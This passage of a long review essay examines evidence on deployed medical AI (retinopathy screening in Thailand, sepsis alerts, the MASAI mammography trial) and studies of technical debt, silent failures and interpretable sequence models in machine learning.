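For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Darkness widens the pupils and gives a clearer photograph, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The test on stored photographs had used only those good enough to grade, so its score could not reflect this problem.

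Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than grading it, but the original study rules required patients with ungradable images to see a specialist. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need treatment, and takes one photograph of each. If the system could grade every image, it would refer 97 patients correctly and 36 by mistake, or 133 in all. If it rejects 21% of the images at random and the clinic refers those patients too, the total rises to about 315. Most of the additional patients have healthy eyes, and some may have to travel a long way for the appointment.

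The system also needed an internet connection to process each image, and during a two-hour outage one clinic screened only 100 patients instead of the usual 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the patients would have to make an unnecessary trip to a distant hospital. The research team later changed the rules so that a specialist would review ungradable images and the patient's records before sending the patient to the hospital.

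The Thai findings do not rule out the system working in practice. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand. Its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. This is somewhat below the offline result, though the two studies defined a serious case differently. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a worse outcome for a different eye-screening tool, used in northern India. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but 60% to 80% in public clinics, where specificity fell as low as 14%. Part of the loss was due to cameras that took poorer images.

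### TREWS, a sepsis alert that doctors answered

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. An early version had an AUC of 0.83 for septic shock on stored intensive care records, no better than the top of Epic's original range. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that during 469,419 patient visits to five hospitals, a later version identified 82% of sepsis cases and sent 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed.

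These figures do not measure the same thing as Epic's, although they look much better. At the clinicians' request, the version of TREWS in that study waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to prevent harm. The 38% also relies on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert, whereas the Michigan team used fixed criteria to evaluate Epic's model.

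*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined whether patients benefited. Of 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, it studied 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients with early confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

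This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an observational study, which Mirugwe wrongly calls a trial. Nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with obvious symptoms or when the ward was well staffed, and either could affect survival in ways that the adjustment missed. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients most likely to die. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the result concerns the value of a prompt response and does not show how many patients would have died without TREWS. Suchi Saria, the study's senior author, also founded a company that sells the system.

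Mirugwe suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it. This is plausible and consistent with the high response rate. But, as Mirugwe acknowledges, the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the hospitals that used them, so comparing them cannot show how much the clinicians' involvement mattered.

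### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial program that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

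Before the trial, the main worry was that a single reader might miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.1. Both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

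Finding more cancers does not prove that patients benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. There were 43 aggressive interval cancers with AI support and 59 without it.

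The 12% reduction could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support might have reduced interval cancers by a third or increased them by nearly a fifth. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. They say the trial was "not powered to show superiority" on this measure (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

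The reported gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found by screening / (cancers found by screening + interval cancers).

With AI support, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. epocrates gives 73.8% for standard screening, and a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, so the value of most of the gain depends on whether those extra cancers were dangerous. Most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier treatment can help with such tumours, but slow-growing tumours can look like this too.

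*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied Transpara to stored Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found and to 45.0% of interval cancers. A top score only sends the images to a second reader, and the radiologists still have to see something suspicious enough to recall the woman, so the 45.0% is not an estimate of how many interval cancers the software would prevent.

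A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. It was better than the older version only at identifying tumours that radiologists already noticed, not those they missed. A developer who reported only the first figure could present this as a clear improvement. The newer version might work as well as the older one in a screening programme, but MASAI did not test it.

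### What each kind of study can show

A retrospective validation, like the 2021 study of Epic's model, is fairly cheap because the records already exist. It can show that a model ranks patients less well than its developer reported, but not that anyone came to harm. Doctors recognised the illness in many of the patients Epic's model missed and gave them antibiotics in time. A silent test adds assurance that the model works with live inputs, but not that staff will use it well. In Thailand, researchers discovered the problems with the lighting and the internet connection only when they went into the clinics.

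In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patient outcomes before and after two San Diego emergency departments switched on a sepsis model. They estimated that the model lowered the death rate among patients with sepsis by 1.9 percentage points. Their estimate allowed for earlier trends, but new staff, a milder flu season or a separate sepsis campaign could still account for part of the difference.

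A sepsis alert can also change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Suppose 1,000 people a year have recorded sepsis and 100 of them die. After the hospital introduces an alert, doctors order more tests and record sepsis in another 250 people with mild cases, all of whom would have recovered anyway. If 100 people still die, mortality among recorded sepsis patients falls from 10% to 8%, although the alert has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all patients, not only those with recorded sepsis, would avoid this error but make a real improvement harder to detect.

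Randomisation deals with both problems if researchers follow everyone they assigned, but it requires very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group. At the 3.3% rate of sepsis in Wong's study, each group would need nearly 100,000 hospital visits, and more if the trial assigned whole wards instead of individual patients.

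Researchers often measure something that changes sooner than survival, such as how quickly patients are treated. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. Faster treatment probably helps, but these figures do not show how many lives it saved.

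Even a good trial tests a particular version of a model in a particular place. In the MASAI trial, AI replaced the second reader for most women in a programme that normally uses two. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so adding the same software would not save a reading and might affect detection differently. An American hospital could rely on MASAI as evidence that AI support can be safe, but would need its own data to estimate the benefit.

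### Which results get published

These well-known cases are not a random sample of medical models. Researchers studied the Epic Sepsis Model because so many hospitals used it, and the first results became news because they were bad. Suppose 200 hospitals use a model and it works badly in 20 of them. If half of the bad results are published but only one in 20 of the good ones, the literature will contain ten failures and nine successes. A reader would conclude that the model fails at about half of hospitals, when it fails at 10%.

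Published studies can also make models look better than they are. Developers have more reason to publish a successful study than a disappointing one, and a hospital that tests a model silently and abandons it may never report the result. Hospitals with their own researchers are more likely to notice and fix problems. All four health systems in Wong's study had retrained the model before using it, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that uses it without retraining.

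Published evaluations cover only a small part of actual use. According to TechTarget, a systematic review of Epic's prediction tools found 22 external validation studies, covering 34 sites, in more than seven years. In the review that includes the Thai trial, only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured the alerts' effect on care or outcomes in practice.

Mirugwe reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 AI-enabled devices by November 2024, and that 60 of them (6%) had been recalled, most often for diagnostic errors. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, so the share of devices with serious problems could be higher.

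## What code archives, practitioners and incident records show

The hospital studies measured how well models predicted and, in some cases, whether patients benefited. They did not measure how much work it took to keep the models running, which was the subject of the 2015 paper. Evidence on that work comes from programmers' code comments, interviews and surveys of practitioners, and records of systems that failed.

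### Debt that programmers admit

Several teams have counted self-admitted technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in comments such as "TODO make this code simpler".

*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The machine learning projects included software for self-driving cars, speech, images and computer games. The researchers ran about 424,000 comments from the machine learning projects and 1.5 million from the others through a text classifier trained to recognise admissions of debt, even without a word like "TODO". One comment it flagged was "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer".

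Researchers drew 100 random samples of 100,000 code comments each from machine learning projects and from other software. The median share of comments in which developers admitted debt was 1.9% for machine learning, about twice the 0.9% for other software. When the researchers counted every comment instead, the shares were 3.5% and 2%, a ratio of 1.75. These results don't fit together well, because if the share across all machine learning comments is 3.5%, the share in a random sample of 100,000 will nearly always be between 3.3% and 3.7%, not 1.9%.

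Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the comparison in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, with 159 projects in each group. They chose the machine learning projects at random from Bhatia's collection and searched GitHub again for ordinary software projects. They also added a third group of projects built around large language models since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

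| | Machine learning | Language-model software | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the current code | 153,602 | 502,592 | 120,791 |
| Share that admit debt | 4.10% | 3.95% | 3.23% |
| Median days from a project's start to its first debt comment | 204 | 492 | 1,005 |
| Debt comments later removed | 53.9% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Files whose first debt comment was later removed | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

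The ratio between machine learning and other software fell to 1.27 because the share of debt comments rose more in other software, from 2% to 3.23%, than in machine learning, from 3.5% to 4.10%. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because machine learning development has matured, but machine learning's own share of debt comments still rose. The second team chose its own ordinary projects, so part of this change could come from which projects its search found.

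### False alarms and missed debt

Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects and found that 166 of them (44%) did not admit any debt. Bhatia and colleagues read 611 flagged comments from machine learning projects and set aside about 40% as false alarms or too vague to classify. Neither team read a sample from ordinary software, though Bhatia and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the classifier makes similar mistakes there.

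With a ratio of 1.27, that assumption matters a great deal. If 44% of the flagged machine learning comments were false alarms, but only 29% of those from other software, the true shares would both be 2.3%.

Classifiers that look for admitted technical debt in code comments also miss some of it. In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues tested one on 1,255 comments from machine learning projects. It found 54% of the 35 comments that admitted debt, or 83% when combined with a search for words such as "todo" and "hacky".

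Even if machine learning code does contain more debt comments, this might have little to do with learned models. Bhatia and colleagues found that programmers rewrote machine learning code much more heavily than other code, although it was less complex. Earlier research had linked heavy rewriting to poor design in ordinary software. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the rewriting might explain the extra debt comments, but they do not claim to have shown a cause.

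### When debt appears and how long it stays

Language-model projects went a median of 492 days before their first debt comment, more than twice as long as machine learning projects. Selvanayagam and colleagues see this as a sign of careful early work, followed by compromises as the software grows more complex. The delay could also be the result of a slow start. If developers admit debt in about 4% of comments, scattered at random, a project with 100 comments has a 98% chance of containing at least one such admission. The language-model projects now average more than 3,000 comments each, but a project that went 492 days without a debt comment probably had very few comments of any kind by then.

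Project age also distorts the comparison. In Bhatia's collection, the median machine learning project had been running for 1.15 years and the median ordinary project for 4.16 years. A one-year-old project cannot contain a debt comment that took three years to appear, so any debt in a young project will seem to have come early. The same problem affects removal times, which Bhatia and colleagues report as a median of 1.1 years for debt comments in machine learning projects and 4.1 years elsewhere. These times are close to the projects' median ages, and the researchers mention the shorter lives of machine learning projects as one possible reason for the difference.

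The two teams also got very different results for how soon files receive debt comments. In the earlier study, the median machine learning file was 10 days old when it received its first one. In the replication, which covered a random half of the same projects, it was 441 days old. Selvanayagam and colleagues say the projects had matured and many short-lived experimental files had gone. But they analysed each project's complete history, and the date of a file's first debt comment does not change afterwards. Newer files may have raised the median, but a 44-fold change suggests that the teams also counted differently.

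For language-model files, the replication gives a median of 1,144 days. The researchers finished collecting data in early November 2025, when a project that began in November 2022 would have been about 1,100 days old. The figure can be right only if some projects contain older code.

Selvanayagam and colleagues found that programmers removed about half of all debt comments, but fewer than 5% of the first ones in each file. They conclude that early shortcuts become practically permanent, and advise teams to review new files more strictly. In the language-model projects, the classifier found 91,046 debt comments in 38,417 files over the projects' full history. If each file's first comment is among the 91,046, programmers removed 4% of the first comments and 82% of the later ones, a gap so large that the two rates probably measure different things. The rate for first comments was also below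 5% in ordinary software, so it does not point to a problem specific to machine learning.

A programmer can delete a comment without fixing the shortcut it describes, or fix the shortcut and forget to delete the comment, so a removed comment is not proof that the debt is gone. In the machine learning projects Bhatia studied, 52% of the removals happened when somebody deleted the whole file. The team may have been clearing away a failed experiment, or may only have moved the code elsewhere.

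In *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2025), Recupito, De Martino and colleagues traced 185 debt comments in 40 projects that use deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). Programmers had written 64 of them while adding features and 55 while fixing bugs. Comments about training and hardware had been in the code longest. But all 185 comments were still in the code, so the sample leaves out any debt that a team had already dealt with. The ages of the surviving comments therefore don't show how long such debt usually lasts.

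### What the comments are about

OBrien and colleagues collected 68,820 debt comments from 2,641 machine learning projects and sorted 856 of them by hand, using categories drawn partly from the 2015 paper. Of the labels specific to machine learning, 31% concerned dependencies on data and 23% dependencies on other code. This seems to be good support for the 2015 paper, which made data dependencies a central part of its argument.

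The category is much broader than the 2015 paper's. Sculley and colleagues were worried about inputs that another team or system might change without notice. OBrien and colleagues also count comments about unfinished work inside one program, which anyone who reads the code can see. For example, "TODO: normalize true states" reminds a programmer to add a step to the data preparation.

None of the 23 types in their list is a feedback loop, an undeclared consumer or a correction cascade. Such problems could still be common, because programmers can admit only the debt they have noticed. If a hospital's model had learned to compensate for a faulty lactate analyser without anyone noticing, its code would contain no "TODO" about it. In *Studying, Identifying, and Fixing Hidden Technical Debt in AI-Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Beena (2026) uses "hidden" for any debt that developers have not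 admitted, and plans to look for it in configuration files, model documentation and hardware settings as well as code.

Some comments in the language-model projects are closer to what the 2015 paper described. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that 11.2% of the comments they classified marked code to be changed once someone else had updated a library, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated". Another 6.3% marked workarounds for something a supplier had not provided, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into tokens). These programmers could see that they depended on a supplier but could do little about it.

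The percentages in these studies are only a rough guide. The replication reports that new kinds of debt made up 15% of the language-model comments in one place and 22.4% in another. Both figures could come from the same 32 comments, divided by 211 for the first and 143 for the second. These different denominators do not explain why requirement debt, meaning missing or incomplete features, appears as both 11.9% and 23.1%. Bhatia and colleagues give the share of debt comments in model-building code as 29.0% in a table and 46.7% in the text.

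It is also hard to tell which parts of a system are most prone to debt. O'Brien and colleagues found more debt comments in data preparation than at any other stage, but point out that this may simply be where most of the code is. Researchers would have to divide each stage's debt comments by its total comments or lines of code to compare stages.

Code archives cover only part of the field. Beena reports that fewer than 15% of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, have a development repository on GitHub. The archives also lack private companies' code, including code for the kind of Google systems on which the 2015 paper was based.

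### What practitioners report

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known interview study of data problems. The researchers spoke to 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa about high-stakes uses of AI, such as detecting cancer, preventing poaching and deciding on loans. They were looking for what they call data cascades, in which a data problem leads to a series of worsening effects later on.

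Suppose staff at a clinic guess patients' weights because the scales are broken. A company trains a model on the clinic's records to recommend drug doses. The records held out for testing also contain guessed weights, so the model scores well. The fault appears only a year later, when another clinic enters accurate weights and the recommended doses are wrong. By then the company may have to collect new data, retrain the model and check every patient who received a dose.

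Sambasivan and colleagues found that 49 of the 53 practitioners they interviewed (92%) had experienced data cascades. They describe cascades as "invisible, delayed, but often avoidable", and blame working practices that undervalue data quality. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* describes the effects as technical debt that builds up over time, which connects the study to the 2015 paper. Both came from Google, but the practitioners interviewed worked in very different settings from the engineers behind the earlier paper.

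The 92% is a share of people rather than projects, so someone who met one cascade in ten years counts the same as someone who deals with one every month. The practitioners also worked in fields where data are often scarce and hard to collect, so the figure may not apply to a company with plenty of automatically recorded data. Still, the 49 cases show much more persuasively than the 2015 paper's mostly hypothetical examples that the problem occurs in many countries and kinds of work.

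*Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* lists 34 possible causes of debt, such as failing to look for outliers or choosing the wrong evaluation metric. The researchers discussed the list with nine practitioners they already knew, in two online sessions. The practitioners kept 30 of the causes and rated 24 as highly relevant, 14 of them in data preparation.

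These numbers depend heavily on what was on the list. Data preparation accounted for 17 of the 34 candidates, so it was likely to rank first. The researchers had listed nothing under deployment or monitoring because they believed those stages do not usually involve writing machine learning code. Selvanayagam and colleagues later found that 30% of the debt comments in language-model projects concerned deployment and monitoring, more than any other stage. The participants also judged whether a problem "may occur in practice", which is easy to agree with and does not measure how often it does.

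Tukur and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 53 other practitioners that covered nine types of AI debt. Respondents dealt with their debt mostly by hand and case by case. The survey shares the main weakness of interviews because it recorded how serious respondents believed the effects were. People may blame debt for delays that had other causes, or fail to recognise debt that was slowing them down.

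Researchers can also collect published accounts of deployment. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that Paleyes and colleagues reviewed 35 such case studies in 2022 and sorted the problems into those concerning data, models, code and organisations. Such a collection covers more industries than one team could visit, but it includes only companies willing to describe their difficulties in public, and they may leave out the embarrassing ones.

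### Failures that set off no alarm

Incident records include systems that failed while all their measurements looked normal, which Bajaj calls "evaluation blindness." One example is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A mistake in a single line of code distorted the updates to a model's parameters, but the usual measure of error still fell during training and scores on test tasks looked plausible. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with another developer's published specification. Nobody knows how many models it affected.

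Bajaj also collected 36 publicly documented failures from court papers, regulators' files, research papers, company reports and the press. Bajaj classes 19 (53%) as silent, meaning no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

This doesn't mean that half of all failures are silent. The 36 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. As with the published studies of hospital models, the worst cases may be the most likely to become public, and Bajaj acknowledges that court and regulatory records over-represent severe incidents. If a silent failure were ten times as likely to become public as one that set off an alert, 53% of publicly known failures would be silent when the true figure was 10%. The bias could also run the other way, because undiscovered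 failures don't appear in any record.

The study's classification raises the share of silent cases because it defines every evaluation failure as silent. Five of the 19 silent cases are evaluation failures, and without that class, 14 of 31 cases (45%) are silent. One of the five is a benchmark study with contaminated test data, which is a flaw in research rather than a breakdown in live use.

The full collection of 50 includes 14 more cases, which Bajaj constructed by combining problems from unnamed companies to cover kinds of failure with few public examples. The abstract nevertheless refers to "50 real-world production incidents". The 53% leaves out the constructed cases, and the study reports 52% with them included. The similarity isn't a sign that the result is robust, although the study presents it as one, because Bajaj both constructed the cases and decided which of them were silent.

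Some of the public incidents did not involve machine learning. In Britain's Horizon scandal, errors in the Post Office's accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The scandal shows the harm that can result when an organisation trusts a computer's output without checking it. But Horizon was a conventional program that did not learn from data, so the case is not evidence about learned models in particular. The 2015 paper's Knight Capital example has the same limitation. Other incidents, such as a ChatGPT outage, involved AI companies but were ordinary technical faults.

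The line between silent and other failures is not clear either. The study opens with a New York lawyer who submitted a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presents this as a failure that no check revealed. But Bajaj, who labelled all the incidents in the study's sample, labelled the detection of this one "delayed", not "silent". An engineer at Meta independently labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time. But the engineer judged what kind of failure each incident was, not whether it was silent, so this agreement does not support the 53%. Bajaj discloses that the study also cites the engineer's research.

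None of the four public infrastructure failures was silent, and the median time to detect one was two hours, compared with 30 days for failures of evaluation. Ordinary alerts detect crashes and long delays, but not wrong answers returned promptly. This is consistent with the 2015 paper's advice to monitor what a model predicts as well as whether it is running, though four or five cases of each kind are too few to estimate the delay reliably.

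### Hours and money

The comments and interviews support the 2015 paper's view that data cause much of the trouble in machine learning systems. The comments also provide some support for its warning about configuration. Bhatia and colleagues found that 12% of the debt comments they could classify concerned settings, such as how long to train a model. Bavota and Russo's earlier study of ordinary software had no such category. The incident records and interviews support the paper's claim that a fault can go unnoticed for a long time.

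The evidence that debt lasts unusually long in machine learning systems is much weaker. In the replication, debt comments lasted a median of 401 days in machine learning projects and 776 days in ordinary ones, and programmers removed a similar share of them from both. The ages of the projects may have affected these figures, which exclude debt that nobody had noticed.

None of the studies measures how much time or money maintenance takes. A count of comments is a poor substitute. If a machine learning project has 41 debt comments that each account for an hour of work a month, and an ordinary project has 32 that each account for three hours, the machine learning project has more admitted debt but loses only 41 hours a month to it, compared with 96 for the ordinary project. The number of practitioners who have experienced a data cascade does not show how long they spent dealing with it. Incident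 records sometimes include the financial loss from a failure, but that is different from the cost of keeping a system in working order.

OBrien and colleagues estimated the effort it took to remove debt by counting how many saved changes a project went through before a comment about the debt disappeared, and how many code elements changed in the edit that removed it. One comment about data disappeared after nine saved changes, in an edit that altered 20 elements. Another, about reorganising the code, disappeared in an edit that altered 355. The researchers accept that they may have measured how urgent a task was instead of how hard it was. A programmer can make a large edit in minutes with an automatic tool, or spend a week finding the one line that needs to change.

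A company that runs both machine learning systems and ordinary programs could learn more from its own time records by comparing the hours people spend on systems of each kind, matched for size and importance, over several years. The comparison would have to include people outside the team that owns the system. If an update to a hospital's lactate analyser disrupted the hospital's early-warning model, the total would include the hours of the nurse who reported that the scores looked wrong and the laboratory technician who traced the cause.

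## Whether interpretable sequence models show what drives their predictions

The nurse and the technician could trace a wrong score faster if the early-warning model showed how it had calculated that score. Some researchers build sequence models designed to show this, while others train an ordinary network and calculate an explanation afterwards. Either kind of explanation helps only if it accurately reflects how the model produced the score, which has often been hard to establish.

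### Designs that show their own working

In the best-known design for hospital records, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, tried to match the accuracy of a recurrent network while giving every diagnosis, drug and procedure its own share of the prediction. The model relies on attention, a set of weights that a network calculates afresh for each patient and that determine how much each part of the record counts. It works in five steps:

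1. vⱼ = E xⱼ. Here xⱼ lists the codes recorded at visit j, and E is a table of learned numbers with one column per code.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and gives each one a weight αⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network reads them in the same order and produces βⱼ, a list of values between −1 and 1 that scale the components of vⱼ.
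4. c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying component by component.
5. risk = σ(W c + b), where σ turns a score into a probability.

Everything inside σ is a sum, so it splits into one term per code:

contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ W (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ, where Eₖ is the column for code k.

Suppose vⱼ has a single component, W is 1 and b is −3. An old visit for a skin problem has α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and v = 1, so it contributes 0.1. A recent visit for an irregular heartbeat has α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and v = 2, so it contributes 1.44. The score is −1.46, which σ converts to a risk of 19%. The heartbeat visit accounts for nearly all of the score's increase from −3.

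The contributions hold only while α and β stay fixed. If they did, deleting the heartbeat code would lower the score by 1.44 and the risk to 5%. But the two recurrent networks also take that code as input, and without it they might raise the old visit's weights to α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, which would make the risk 9%. A reader can see exactly how RETAIN combined its weights with the record, but not why the networks produced those weights.

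RETAIN predicted heart failure from 18 months of records with an AUC of 0.8705, against 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression on counts of codes. The evidence for its explanations was much weaker. Choi and colleagues examined one patient, whose heart problems contributed far more to the prediction than earlier skin problems. When they added two heart drugs to the record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%, and they suggested that proper medication can reduce the risk. But the drop shows only how the model responds to the drug codes, so it isn't evidence that the drugs help patients.

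Other designs restrict what the model can store or compare. A prototype model stores a few typical patients and bases its prediction on how closely a new patient resembles each one. If a patient has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype with a 60% risk and 0.3 to one with a 4% risk, the average risk, weighted by similarity, is 46%. A doctor can look up both prototypes, but if a neural network calculates the similarities, the doctor still can't see why two patients are rated as similar.

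A finite-state model is always in one of a fixed number of states and follows a table of rules for moving between them. A model monitoring a patient might move from "routine" to "watch" after a high lactate result, and from "watch" to "alert" after a fall in blood pressure. Anyone can check the table, but it grows quickly as the model tracks more facts. Tracking eight yes-or-no facts about a patient can take 256 states.

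A hidden Markov model also has states, but it cannot observe them directly, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates these after every new reading x:

new probability of state k ∝ P(x | k) × Σⱼ (old probability of state j) × P(k | j).

Suppose a stable patient has a 5% chance of starting to deteriorate in any four-hour period, and a deteriorating patient has an 80% chance of continuing to. Low blood pressure appears in 10% of readings from stable patients and 60% of those from deteriorating ones. If a patient was certainly stable in the previous period, one low reading raises the probability of deterioration to 24%, and a second in the next period raises it to 64%. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the training program finds the states, and people label them "stable" or "deteriorating" afterwards. Choi and colleagues considered such states too abstract to explain much.

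In all these designs, the quantities shown are part of the calculation that produces the prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. This procedure can work with models not designed to be interpretable, but the explanation may not match what the model does.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A doctor cannot be sure whether an explanation is faithful to the model from how convincing it seems. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model.

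Researchers often measure faithfulness by deleting parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after they delete the entries that the explanation marks as important. Sufficiency is the fall after they delete everything else. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% risk, and two methods each highlight two entries in the record:

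| | Explanation A: hour of the blood sample, extra test order | Explanation B: lactate, blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the highlighted entries | 10% | 37% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03 |
| Risk with only the highlighted entries | 35% | 12% |
| Sufficiency | 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 |

Most doctors would prefer explanation B, because lactate and blood pressure are good medical reasons for concern, but explanation A is faithful. It also shows that the model depends on the hospital's routine, which its developers would want to know.

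Deletion-based measures have two weaknesses. If a model predicts a 40% risk whenever lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient has both, deleting only one of them leaves the prediction unchanged, so an important entry appears irrelevant. Deletion can also create a record unlike any in the training data. The prediction may then fall because the record is unusual rather than because the deleted entry mattered.

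Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, avoided the second problem by generating artificial data in which they knew which values carried the signal. They replaced values with others from the original distribution instead of deleting them. All the networks they analysed were more than 95% accurate, yet the explanation methods often failed to find the informative values. Many found the right moment but highlighted nearly every variable at that moment. The methods with the steepest drops in accuracy after masking usually had among the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop did not show that a method had found the right values. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore more convincing as evidence that an explanation is bad than as evidence that it is good.

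### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. An imperfect explanation must be wrong for some cases, and a user may not know which. A team that uses a separate explanation also has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

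This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a whole model. An explanation with a narrower scope can be exact. For example, a team can delete the lactate result, run the model again and report how much the predicted risk changed. The reported change is correct for the shortened record, though it does not describe how the model works in general.

Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. Models with fewer inputs are also less exposed to typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

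The heart failure results suggest that this does not extend easily to sequences. Logistic regression's AUC was eight points lower than the recurrent network's. But it received only counts of codes, not their order, and better inputs might have closed part of the gap. Rudin's claim concerns data that analysts have already organised into meaningful inputs, and Rudin acknowledged that readable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build. In terms of technical debt, building one means doing more work now so that finding faults takes less work later.

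The most famous medical example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that adds up a separate term for each input:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Doctors can inspect each of the model's terms separately. They found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, although it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma so intensively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have sent these patients away without the care that had kept them alive.

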